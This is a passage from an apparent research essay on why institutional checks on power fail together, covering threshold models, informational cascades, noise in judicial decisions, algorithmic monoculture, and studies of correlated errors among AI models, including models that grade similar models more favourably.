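In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) worked out how such a silence breaks. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will. Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 acts first. The person with threshold 1 then joins, which brings in the person with threshold 2, and the chain continues until all 100 have joined.

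If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still acts, but everyone else is waiting for at least two others to act, so the movement stops at one person. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. A newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

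The same arithmetic applies to 100 officials and editors deciding whether to say publicly that an order is illegal. A judge with life tenure might speak alone, while a reporter on a short contract might wait for a dozen others. Granovetter similarly expected teachers without tenure to wait for more colleagues before going on strike. A government that wants silence may therefore need to dismiss only the one person who would have spoken second, rather than frighten everybody.

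The chain can also cross from one institution to another, as when a court ruling emboldens an editor, whose story then emboldens a legislator.

Real people are less mechanical than this, and Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior makes collective behavior less sensitive to small changes in who is present. If any one of the 99 onlookers in the stalled crowd acts on impulse, two people are acting, and the chain restarts and reaches everyone.

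### Following others sincerely

People can also fall silent together without being afraid. In an informational cascade, each person ignores their own evidence and follows earlier people's choices, because those choices seem to outweigh it. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that this can be rational for each person and still lead everyone to the wrong answer.

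Suppose newspapers decide one after another whether to publish an allegation that a minister took bribes. Before any evidence, the allegation is as likely to be true as false. Each paper has its own evidence, which is right 70% of the time, and can see whether earlier papers published but not what evidence they had. A paper publishes if it thinks the minister is more likely guilty than innocent.

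1. The first paper's evidence favors the minister, so it does not publish.
2. The second paper's evidence also favors him, so it does not publish either. With opposite evidence it would have been undecided and might have tossed a coin.
3. The third paper's evidence is against him. But two papers have passed on the story, which leaves him 57% likely to be innocent, so the third paper passes too.
4. The fourth paper learns nothing from the third, which would have passed whatever its evidence was. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third, and so is every later paper.

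After 100 papers have passed, their silence still reflects only the first two papers' evidence. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, papers like these have a 25% chance of eventually settling on the wrong answer. A single paper relying on its own evidence would be wrong 30% of the time, so the other 99 lower the chance of error by only about five percentage points.

Suppose someone leaks a memo that implicates the minister, and that such memos are right only 65% of the time, less often than any paper's own evidence. For a paper that already has evidence against him, the chance that he is guilty rises from 43% to 59%, so it publishes. A paper whose evidence favors him still doesn't publish. The papers are using their own evidence again, so later papers can learn from their decisions. In a version where each person's evidence is right 75% of the time, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated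 that people end up in the correct cascade 81% of the time without public information, and 98% of the time with an average of ten public releases per 1,000 decisions.

The same memo might not get frightened editors to publish, because they may already know the minister is guilty. They need to learn that other papers will publish, or that they can publish safely. Conformity enforced by punishment also tends to get stronger as more people conform, whereas a cascade is based on the same thin evidence however long it lasts.

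### Leipzig and Petrograd

In June 1953, half a million East Germans joined a revolt, and the authorities violently suppressed it. Mass demonstrations were unheard of for the next 36 years. On September 25, 1989, people in Leipzig began to march on Mondays, and on November 6 more than 300,000 took part, according to political scientist Susanne Lohmann's *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (1997). The Berlin Wall fell three days later. *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, a 1995 book by Karl-Dieter Opp, Peter Voss and Christiane Gern, stresses that no group organized the huge gathering of October 9 and that the government did not try to crush it.

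In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994), Lohmann analyzed 42 Monday demonstrations held in Leipzig in five waves between 1989 and 1991. She argues that the marches made public what many people had known only privately about how bad the regime was, and that the regime could not survive this. Attendance later fell because the marches had less left to reveal. Lohmann calls this an informational cascade, but the marchers in her account revealed what they knew instead of ignoring it, as the newspapers in the example above did.

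The slow decline in attendance somewhat supports her account. If people had only been waiting until it was safe to march, attendance should have stayed high after the danger passed. But many may have stopped marching because they already had much of what they wanted.

Institutions can change position even faster than crowds. In early 1917 the regiments that normally protected the Russian tsar in Petrograd were at the front, and most of their replacements were new recruits who had more in common with the city's residents. On February 23, locked-out workers, people in food queues and women marching for Women's Day filled the streets. The new regiments fell apart when they met the crowds, and the dynasty fell within four days. Both the tsar's friends and his enemies had thought the army was reliable. An army isn't usually a check on power, but soldiers who won't fire on a crowd act as one, just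 as a civil servant does by refusing an illegal order.

A quick reversal can also come too late for many victims, because an institution that waits until refusal is safe provides little protection during an abuse. In December 1989, Romania's army reluctantly repressed protesters until it realized that the regime was finished, according to *Streets and Crowds in (Post-) Communist Romania*.

### Can these theories predict anything?

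Models of protest can allow several outcomes for the same group of people. In one of Lohmann's examples, ten people must decide separately whether to revolt, and the regime falls if at least three do. Each knows only their own cost of joining. Three patterns of behavior are stable, depending on what people expect of one another: nobody joins, and the regime never falls; each person joins with a probability of about 4%, and it falls less than 1% of the time; or each joins with a probability of about 28%, and it falls 57% of the time. An observer who knew everything about the ten people except their expectations could not predict which pattern would occur.

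Kuran accepts that such revolutions are hard to foresee and offers his theory partly to explain why. But this makes the theory easy to fit to events afterwards. It can attribute continued quiet to contentment or to thresholds that were too high, and an uprising to hidden discontent. Much of the evidence of hidden dissent in Iran also comes from accounts given after the revolution, when, Kuran warns, people exaggerate how early they turned against the old regime.

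Lohmann made a similar complaint about Opp, Voss and Gern's survey of 1,300 Leipzig residents, which was taken a year after the protests, when everyone knew they had succeeded. Opp replied that we learn much more about protesters' attitudes from surveys than from Lohmann's formal model, which he thought relied on unrealistic assumptions and too little evidence. Anonymous surveys taken before a reversal would be a better test than either.

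Cascades can also spread repression. Granovetter's arithmetic applies equally to 100 editors deciding whether to dismiss a columnist who criticizes the government. A cascade that ends one silence can also lead to another. After the Iranian revolution, the new regime executed or imprisoned thousands of people who had risked their lives demonstrating against the shah. Kuran's explanation is that its leaders had just seen how quickly a government's support can vanish, and suspected that some of their own supporters were pretending.

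### Would silence caused by AI last longer?

People who hide their views still hold them, and Kuran told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in an interview that people dislike falsifying their preferences, so they have a reason to stop as soon as they safely can. People who relied on an AI model may have no hidden doubts to reveal. Suppose a court, an audit office and a newspaper all accept the same model's mistaken conclusion that a contract was lawful. A whistleblower who disputes it may find that nobody at any of the three had privately noticed the problem.

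In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny instead of working one out. In three experiments, 1,372 people answered reasoning questions, and some could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to give right or wrong answers. Compared with having no chatbot, accuracy in the first experiment was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when they made mistakes. Paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback did not eliminate the effect.

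Unlike a frightened official, who knows that something is wrong, people who have accepted a wrong answer from a chatbot may be sure that nothing is. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) describes how such a mistaken belief could last. A person adopts a belief because of a model's output, acts on it, and then holds it as their own in later decisions. The paper adds that an update to a widely used model could shift many people's beliefs in the same direction. Its argument is conceptual, and it does not test how often this happens.

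In the newspaper example, the leaked memo worked because papers had evidence of their own to return to. Suppose instead that they had gathered none and all relied on an AI tool that is right 75% of the time and has cleared the minister. After the leak he is still 62% likely to be innocent, so no paper publishes. A second memo, from a separate source and as reliable as the first, would persuade every paper to publish at once, but they would still be acting as a single check because none had investigated the story.

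This contrast can overstate the advantage of human checks, however, because people sometimes have no hidden knowledge either. Before the Iraq war, almost no American analyst disputed the existence of Iraq's supposed chemical weapons.

A model's errors are also easier to find than fear, because auditors can test for them directly. They can give a model thousands of test cases, change one detail at a time and compare the answers. If they find a fault, the developer may be able to correct it for every customer at once or restore an earlier version. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that researchers may eventually be able to examine an AI system's reasoning more deeply than anyone can examine a person's. It also proposes that agencies keep fuller records and undergo continuing audits when they use AI. A government cannot remove its judges' fear so directly. Stronger legal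 protection can help, but only once judges believe that it will hold.

Testing has its own limits. Auditors need to know the right answer, and they may miss an error if they rely on the same model to check the results. Correcting the model changes its future answers, but not the decisions officials have already made or the beliefs they now hold as their own. A government that benefits from the error may also not want anyone to fix it.

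Errors from a shared model are therefore probably quicker to correct, once somebody has found them, than silence caused by fear, but they may take longer to notice. When people are silent out of fear, many of them already know about the abuse, but nobody can predict when they will speak.

### Do people lose skills when they rely on AI?

An official who formed no view at the time can still examine the case later, if they know how to do the work without AI. Medicine offers the most direct evidence on whether experienced professionals keep such skills, and it is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly measured doctors' performance without AI after they had worked with it. In that study, 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies in the three months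 before the centers introduced AI and 22.4% in the three months after. The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so changes in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. It measured how often each doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimeters across. Among experienced doctors, the rates were 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterward. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had AI. Their rate afterward was 36.3%, which was not significantly different from their starting rate after adjustment for differences between patients. The trial had too few doctors to rule out a modest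 decline. The Polish doctors also worked in centers that were still using AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss may fade as doctors practice without AI.

Randomized experiments show a short-term effect more clearly, but on simpler tasks. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants an AI assistant while they solved fraction problems, then removed it without warning. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of the remaining problems, compared with 74% for those who never had it. The rules for excluding participants may have exaggerated this gap. In a larger experiment that corrected this flaw, the figures were 71% and 77%. Sessions in both experiments lasted about 15 minutes and had no penalty for wrong answers, so some people may have lost interest rather than ability.

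Other recent studies have similar findings. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) finds that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on math problems and the knowledge they retained. It contrasts this with calculators and search engines, which left the reasoning to the student. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people who had asked for AI help did worse once it was gone, though they may have been weaker to begin with. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews several such experiments, including one in which a tutoring version of the AI avoided most of the harm. It cautions that the experiments do not establish a lasting loss of skill.

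### How far does this apply to officials?

None of these studies measured judges, auditors or civil servants. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (2026) warns that government case workers could lose skills by handing critical tasks to AI, but it reasons by analogy with other fields. *Fault Lines* (2026) reports interviews in which people working in the British public sector described colleagues who trusted AI output too readily. One interviewee described a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarize an assessment. The summary described something completely different, and if the social worker hadn't read it and caught the error, the person being assessed might have received the wrong care plan.

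Officials could fare better or worse than the people in these experiments. Most of the experiments tested people on simple or unfamiliar tasks for a short time, while a senior auditor has years of practice to draw on. But while a hospital can count the growths its doctors find, an audit office has no comparable count of the frauds it missed, so its staff's skills could decline for years before anyone noticed.

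How officials use AI probably matters too. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of problems on their own, while those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI. Participants chose how to use it, so the gap may partly reflect existing differences between the groups.

New recruits are a greater concern than experienced staff. If a whistleblower comes forward, an experienced auditor who accepted a model's summary of a ministry's accounts can go back and examine the accounts, but someone who has only ever audited with AI may not know where to start.

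## Does inconsistency between human officials protect us by accident?

Two experienced auditors working without AI may disagree about the same accounts. Managers usually treat this as a defect, and a tool that gave every auditor the same answer would remove it. But if a government wants ten officials to approve something illegal, the public benefits when they don't all think alike. Human inconsistency may protect people by accident, and the public would lose that protection if the officials all followed one AI model.

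### Bias and noise

Bias is the average error in a set of judgments, and noise is unwanted variation between people who judge the same case. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, compare the two to shots at a target. Bias is like a bent gunsight that sends every shot to the same side, and noise is like the scatter of shots from poor marksmen. Researchers can measure how much judges disagree without knowing the right sentence for a case, just as someone looking at the back of the target can see the scatter without knowing where the bull's-eye is.

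According to a standard identity in slides published by the National Academies, mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared, where noise is the standard deviation of the judgments. Suppose the right sentence is 5 years and two judges give 4 and 10. Their errors are −1 and +5, so the mean squared error is 13. Their average sentence is 7 years, so the bias is 2. Each sentence is 3 years from that average, so the noise is 3. Squaring the bias and noise and adding them gives 4 + 9 = 13.

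If both judges had given 7 years, the bias would be unchanged but the mean squared error would fall from 13 to 4. Reducing noise always lowers this measure of error as long as the bias doesn't grow. This is one reason Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm*, sees promise in algorithms for public agencies, although he accepts that they can also perpetuate discrimination.

### How much do officials disagree?

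In 1979, interviewers presented 264 US federal judges with the same 16 invented cases of bank robbery and fraud. *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) analyzed the sentences given by 208 of them. The average prison term was seven years. Two randomly chosen judges differed by more than 3.5 years on average for the same case, according to Kahneman and his coauthors' essay *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’* (2021).

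The facts of the case explained 45% of the variation in prison terms. Differences in how harsh judges were overall explained 21%, and differences in how they reacted to particular facts, such as whether the crime was robbery or fraud, explained another 23%. The choice of judge therefore mattered about as much as the facts of the case.

These percentages are a rough guide to real courtrooms. Each invented case contained only seven facts, and Clancy and colleagues acknowledged that judges might have agreed more if they had known more. Kahneman and his coauthors expect more disagreement in real courtrooms, because real cases are harder to judge. The survey also predates the federal sentencing guidelines of 1987, which Congress called for partly to reduce this variation.

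Asylum decisions vary even more. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) examines how US officials decide whether to protect people who fear persecution at home. Among judges who received their cases at random, one granted asylum to 5% of applicants and another to 88%. The judge's gender and previous career affected an applicant's chances, as did having a lawyer.

The gaps between judges have lasted. In 2007, one New York immigration judge denied 9.5% of asylum claims and another denied 91.6%, according to TRAC, a research group that compiles federal records. In San Francisco, one judge granted 97.1% of claims and another granted 4.8% over the six years to August 2025 (TRAC, 2025).

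Different grant rates can partly reflect different applicants. Henrik Sigstad avoided this problem by studying more than 2,900 cases from five courts in Norway, Brazil and the United States, each decided by a panel of several judges. He explains in BI Norwegian Business School's *Are strict judges always strict?* that in up to half of the cases on which judges disagreed, a judge who was usually more lenient than a colleague took the stricter side. For example, a judge who is tough on drug crime may be lenient toward fraud.

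Much of this variation reflects stable habits rather than passing moods. In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) trained several computer models, each on the child custody rulings of a single French appeal judge, and another on rulings from many judges. The best single-judge models scored about 93% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 83% for the general model, even though it had 20 to 100 times as many rulings to learn from. The patterns a model learned from one judge did not carry over to others.

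### How disagreement can stop an abuse

Suppose a government needs ten officials to approve an illegal order, and a single refusal stops it. Each official privately scores the order from 0 (clearly lawful) to 100 (clearly unlawful) and refuses if the score is above 50. The correct score is 70, but loyalty to the government pulls the officials' average down to 40. Their scores follow a bell curve around that average, with a standard deviation of 10.

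Each official then has about a 16% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of the ten refuses is 82%. Suppose they all adopt a tool that always gives the average score of 40. Their mean squared error falls from 1,000 to 900, so they are more accurate, but nobody refuses.

One refusal can also spread through appeals. If one trial judge rejects a policy that others have upheld, people who lost can point to the conflicting decision, and a higher court has a reason to settle the question for everyone. The US Supreme Court often takes cases because lower courts disagree. If every trial judge had upheld the policy, the question might never have reached the Court. An unusual refusal can also start the kind of chain Granovetter described, in which each person who acts leads the next to act.

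When a single official decides each case and there is no appeal, a refusal may protect only one person. If a government tries to deport 1,000 people illegally and each has a 16% chance of drawing a judge who objects, about 840 of them will still lose their cases.

Noise also helps the government whenever it needs only one approval. Suppose police want an unlawful search warrant, and each of ten judges has a 16% chance of granting it. If the police can ask one judge after another, their chance of getting the warrant is about 82%. More generally, noise helps whichever side can keep trying. Judges' habits are also fairly stable, so a government that can choose its judge may succeed on the first attempt. The safety of disagreement between judges therefore depends largely on assigning cases randomly and limiting repeat applications.

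### Who pays for the protection

Inconsistency harms people whose cases have nothing to do with an abuse of power. A refugee with a strong claim in San Francisco could get the judge who granted 97.1% of claims or the one who granted 4.8%. If the second judge sends her back to face persecution, she gains nothing from the chance that varied judges will someday block an illegal order. Officials who vary this much will also block lawful policies and approve claims they should reject.

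Inconsistency between judges doesn't by itself justify forcing them to be uniform. *Refugee Roulette* recommended better training and more effective, independent appeals rather than quotas for asylum decisions. These changes would correct some bad decisions without telling judges in advance how many people to admit. Stephen Legomsky, an immigration law scholar, also warned against drastic remedies in an article that Washington University in St. Louis describes in *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*.

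### What noise can't do

Noise offers little protection against a strong bias that all officials share. If loyalty pulled the ten officials' average score down to 20 instead of 40, the chance that at least one refuses would fall from 82% to about 1.3%. More noise would raise that chance, but it would also make officials' ordinary decisions more arbitrary.

Officials who disagree widely can still all move in the same direction. Immigration judges granted 38.2% of asylum claims in August 2024 and 19.2% a year later, according to TRAC figures summarized by Cohen Tucker Law. The fall began under President Biden and continued under President Trump. Changes in who applied may explain part of it, so the figures don't prove that a common influence moved the judges. They do show that the overall grant rate can change quickly even when judges differ greatly from one another.

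Noise within the courts also does little to stop them from failing together with the press or the legislature. Suppose fear halves the chance that any judge, editor or legislator will object to an abuse. The judges may still disagree with one another, but all three institutions have become more likely to fail on the same occasions. Assigning judges by lot adds some randomness that newspapers don't share, which slightly lowers the correlation between court failures and press failures. But it does so partly by making courts fail on easy cases they would otherwise have decided correctly.

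A random refusal is also less useful than a principled one. An official who refuses on a whim is no more likely to object to a terrible order than to a mildly improper one, and may give in when a minister calls. But human disagreement is only partly random. Clancy and colleagues attributed about 40% of the differences in judges' average prison terms to factors such as their political ideology, their region and their views on what punishment is for. Some variation between officials therefore reflects differences in values, which can produce principled resistance.

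A government can reduce that variety by appointing only like-minded officials, so that even hundreds of judges can include few dissenters. TRAC finds that immigration courts with more judges tend to have wider gaps between judges, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with unusual views. But the tendency is loose, since El Paso and Tucson each had five judges and very different levels of agreement.

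### When officials vote

So far, we have assumed that one refusal is enough to stop the order. Many courts and committees instead decide by majority, and the classic argument for trusting them is the Condorcet jury theorem. If every member of a group has the same chance, above 50%, of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, then the chance that the majority is right approaches 100% as the group grows.

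The political scientist Krishna Ladha extended the theorem to correlated votes in 1992. He showed that a majority vote can still be right more often than the average voter if the votes are not too strongly correlated, but this advantage shrinks as the correlation rises.

Suppose, for example, that the evidence is fair in three-quarters of cases, where each official is right 70% of the time, and misleading in the rest, where each is right only 30% of the time. Each official is then right 60% of the time overall. If their errors are independent within each kind of case, the correlation between any two officials' votes is only 0.125.

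| Number of officials | Majority right if votes are independent | Majority right with misleading cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 67% |
| 101 | 98% | 75% |

With five officials, the correlation makes almost no difference. With 101, the majority is right on nearly every fair case and wrong on nearly every misleading one. Adding officials averages out their individual random errors but not the error they share, so the majority's accuracy can't rise above 75% however many join.

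In the misleading cases, a majority vote also overrules the few officials who are right. If five officials each have a 30% chance of recognizing an abuse, a majority will recognize it only 16% of the time, but at least one will 83% of the time. A rule that lets any one official stop an order makes better use of dissenters, but if each official wrongly objects to 30% of lawful orders, it also blocks 83% of those orders.

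### How a better algorithm can make everyone worse off

Monoculture means many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models that behave alike. The usual worry is that a shared model will meet conditions it handles badly, as a single disease can destroy a field planted with one crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing a model can do harm even under ordinary conditions.

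In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

Under certain conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which both firms choose the algorithm although both would do better if they both used people. The proof starts with an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it does equally well with the algorithm or a human evaluator. But a firm with a human evaluator does better if its rival also has one, because a less accurate rival more often leaves the best candidate available. Both firms would therefore do better if they both used people than if they both used this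 algorithm. If the algorithm is very slightly more accurate, each firm does better by choosing it whatever the other does, but both still end up worse off than if they both used people.

The losses in the paper's examples are small. In one with three candidates, the total value of the hires was about 4% lower with the algorithm. In another with three firms, each firm's expected result was 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 with people. The effect disappears if the algorithm is much more accurate than people, and it never occurs under one standard model of ranking errors.

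*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026; a different Kleinberg) later proved a limit on the damage. When firms choose their own sources of advice, the total value of their hires is at least half of the best achievable, for any number of firms and any mixture of shared and private sources. The proof assumes that each source is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. The loss can be arbitrarily large if there is no limit on how far sources can violate this assumption.

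### Is monoculture as bad as critics think?

Raghavan has since argued, with the philosopher Brian Hedden, that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose (Hedden and Raghavan 2026, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*). They first address the objection that a shared algorithm will shut the same people out of every job. They reply that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not the firms share a ranking, though sharing changes which ten. They also find no general reason to expect that a shared ranking will more often exclude every member of a particular social group.

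A second objection to monoculture is that it leaves applicants too little control over their prospects, or makes a single test too easy to game. Hedden and Raghavan find that these considerations can count for or against monoculture. For example, separate systems reward people who can afford to submit many applications.

Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. Between them, firms with separate algorithms have more independent estimates of each candidate, so they tend to hire better people. Separate algorithms also explore more. If a good option gets poor results at first through bad luck, people who all see the same records may all abandon it, while groups with their own records may keep trying it. They prove that, in a simple model with two options, people who share one set of records are more likely to misidentify the better option over a long enough period.

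A single system could recover much of this information by combining many algorithms. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, Hedden and Raghavan compared firms that shared one ordinary estimate of each candidate, firms that made separate estimates, and firms that shared the average of all the separate estimates. Firms that shared the average made the best hires, firms that made separate estimates did nearly as well, and firms that shared one ordinary estimate did worst.

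But a system that combined every hiring manager's opinion would have to ask each manager about every candidate, which might defeat the purpose of automation. The simulations also overstate the benefits of separate judgment by assuming that errors are independent. Real managers share prejudices, such as overrating attractive applicants, and algorithms often learn from overlapping data. Researchers would need to measure how much the errors of real AI models overlap.

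### From hiring to checks on power

The reply about exclusion depends on a fixed number of jobs. Checks on power have no equivalent, so the objection that fails for hiring still applies to them. A whistleblower with evidence of a crime needs only one court, newspaper or auditor to act on it. If they all rely on the same model, they may all accept the evidence or all dismiss it, and none has to accept what another turned down. Hedden and Raghavan similarly concede that a shared ranking probably would exclude more people from film awards, because every jury can honor the same actor. They leave criminal justice to future work.

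*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) offers a more suitable measure for such cases. The measure is how often every decision-maker fails the same person, divided by how often that would happen if failures were independent. The same ratio can be calculated for institutions, and was 44 in the earlier example of four checks with a correlation of 0.5.

The guarantee that firms will achieve at least half of the best possible result does not carry over either. It concerns the total value of many hires, so one firm's good choice can make up for another's bad one. In a joint failure every check fails, so no check's success can make up for another's failure. The ratio for those four checks would reach 125 if they always failed together. A blind spot that makes a model rank lawful orders as more suspicious than unlawful ones would also break the assumption behind the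 guarantee.

Competition helps checks on power less than it helps firms. A firm can profit by finding good candidates whom a shared algorithm missed, so it has a reason to look for new information. Newspapers, which attract readers with original stories, and opposition parties, which look for scandals, have a similar reason. Courts and audit offices gain much less from disagreeing with everyone else.

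How a single system combines many algorithms determines whether it could replace separate checks. For the ten officials whose average score for the illegal order was 40, a system that averaged their ten scores would cross the threshold of 50 less than 0.1% of the time, while the chance that at least one official would refuse is 82%. Averaging makes the system more accurate but nearly useless as an alarm. A system that raised the alarm whenever any score passed 50 would keep the 82% chance of an alarm, along with all the false alarms. Designers could also have the system show officials how far the scores disagreed, so they could investigate the outliers. Any such system would give someone who wanted to tamper with the scores a single place to do it.

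The argument about exploration applies more strongly to checks on power than to hiring. Firms can't all hire the same person, so some must try candidates the algorithm ranks lower. But nothing prevents every auditor and reporter from examining the same ministry and ignoring another. If they share a model that rates a corrupt ministry as low-risk, nobody examines it or finds the evidence that would correct the rating.

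Hedden and Raghavan point out that a little randomness can be enough to solve this kind of problem. An audit office could choose some of its targets by lottery, whatever the model recommends. This would keep part of the benefit of noise and be much less unfair than inconsistent asylum rulings, because the selection of those targets would be random but the auditors' conclusions would not.

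## Do different AI models make the same mistakes, and more often than people do?

A court and a newspaper that buy AI models from rival companies gain little independence if the two models make the same mistakes. Researchers have compared models on exam answers, forecasts, essays, contracts and data analysis, and have often found that models from different companies share mistakes and habits. It is harder to say whether models share more mistakes than people do, because many of the tests included no people.

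### When two models are both wrong

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. It used two public collections of results on multiple-choice exams. Stanford University's HELM collection covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. The models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. A collection from the AI company Hugging Face covered 349 models and 12,032 harder questions, most with ten options. There the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

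More accurate models shared more wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. On the Hugging Face questions, the average pair of models matched about 30 percentage points more often than random picks would. Two models from the same company matched about 7 points more often than otherwise similar models from different companies, so switching to a second supplier would remove only a small part of the excess.

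Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure and found the same trend. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are independent. A chance-adjusted measure therefore subtracts the expected agreement and divides by the most that could remain:

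similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models actually agreed on 91% of questions, their similarity would be 0.5, halfway between independence and complete agreement. Goel and colleagues' version also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and factors in each model's confidence. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

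Shared mistakes are especially a problem when one model checks another. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a large model from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a more accurate model from Meta as right 67% of the time. An auditor who uses a second AI tool to check an AI-written report may therefore miss mistakes that both tools make.

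The overlap was even greater in a test of legal knowledge. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, because most of the models outvoted the few that had the right answer. The same can happen among officials when most of them misread a misleading case.

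How often every model fails at once matters most for checks on power. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that on each of two sets of questions, all the models compared were wrong together about 3% of the time. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46 in one set and 0.38 in the other. From these averages, a standard statistical model with a single common factor would predict that all the models fail together on only 0.1% and 0.5% of questions, respectively. The gap remained when the researchers kept only one model per provider family, though they warn that this simple calculation exaggerates the gap.

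The average correlation understates the risk of joint failure here, whereas it overstated the risk in the earlier example of a newspaper that failed independently of three other checks. However, the 3% comes from a small number of questions, and errors in the answer key may make every model look wrong on some of them.

### How much agreement should we expect?

Every claim that models agree too much depends on a null model, which is an assumption about how often they would agree if their mistakes were independent. Kim and colleagues assume that models without the right answer would pick at random among the wrong ones. But exam writers make some wrong options tempting, and students who work independently but make the same slip will choose the same wrong answer.

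Their hiring simulation shows how much the assumption matters. Twenty firms each used a randomly chosen AI model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. Random ranking would have left out only 0.3%, but it assumes the firms know nothing about the applicants. If every firm had judged applicants perfectly, they would all have interviewed the same quarter and left out 75%. We therefore can't tell from the 20% figure alone whether the models shared errors or agreed about who was qualified.

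Question difficulty can produce a similar illusion. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half hard. Two models each answer 90% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones correctly, and nothing else links their errors. Each is right 60% of the time overall, so from accuracy alone we would expect both to be wrong on 16% of the questions. But both are wrong on 25%, because both miss most of the hard ones. The simple chance-adjusted formula gives them a similarity of 0.375, even though neither influenced the other and they have no common flaw.

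Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalyzed the data with difficulty in mind. They include a coauthor of the Kim paper and a coauthor of the original paper on algorithmic monoculture. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing in which the chance that a model answers an item correctly is

Φ(a × ability + d)

where d sets how easy the item is, a sets how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the result into a probability. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so the method can also allow for tempting wrong options. Most of the excess agreement shrank substantially, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

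This doesn't prove that the models are independent, because the method estimates how hard each question is from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the method treats the questions they all get wrong as hard and misses the shared error. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with 57 simple programs that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, a type of program that combines many decision trees, and they tended to make similar errors. The random forests looked unrelated when Jo and colleagues analyzed them alone. Their similarity appeared only when the analysis included other types of program. The same happened with OpenAI's models in the HELM data. Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough null model can account for any pattern of agreement.

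Jo and colleagues leave open whether the HELM models are independent once difficulty is taken into account or too uniform for anyone to tell. But they see evidence of some real monoculture in the Hugging Face models, which form two clusters that seem to reflect who developed the models and how, rather than which subjects they are good at. They advise researchers to decide on theoretical grounds what the null model should account for, and then to check whether their conclusions hold under other reasonable choices.

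Goel and colleagues concluded that question difficulty was a minor factor in the agreement between models, because models were only slightly more alike on harder questions. Jo and colleagues estimated a separate difficulty for every answer option, which can account for much more of the agreement.

A joint failure on a hard case is still a joint failure for the public, and the calculation of how four checks fail together used this kind of shared difficulty. But the comparison with people depends on who finds the case hard. If everyone does, human officials would probably have failed on it together too, and AI has not made things worse. If only AI models do, replacing people with models creates a joint failure that did not exist before. To separate these possibilities, people have to answer the same questions as the models, because models' answers alone are not enough, however sophisticated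 the null model.

### Forecasts that miss in the same direction

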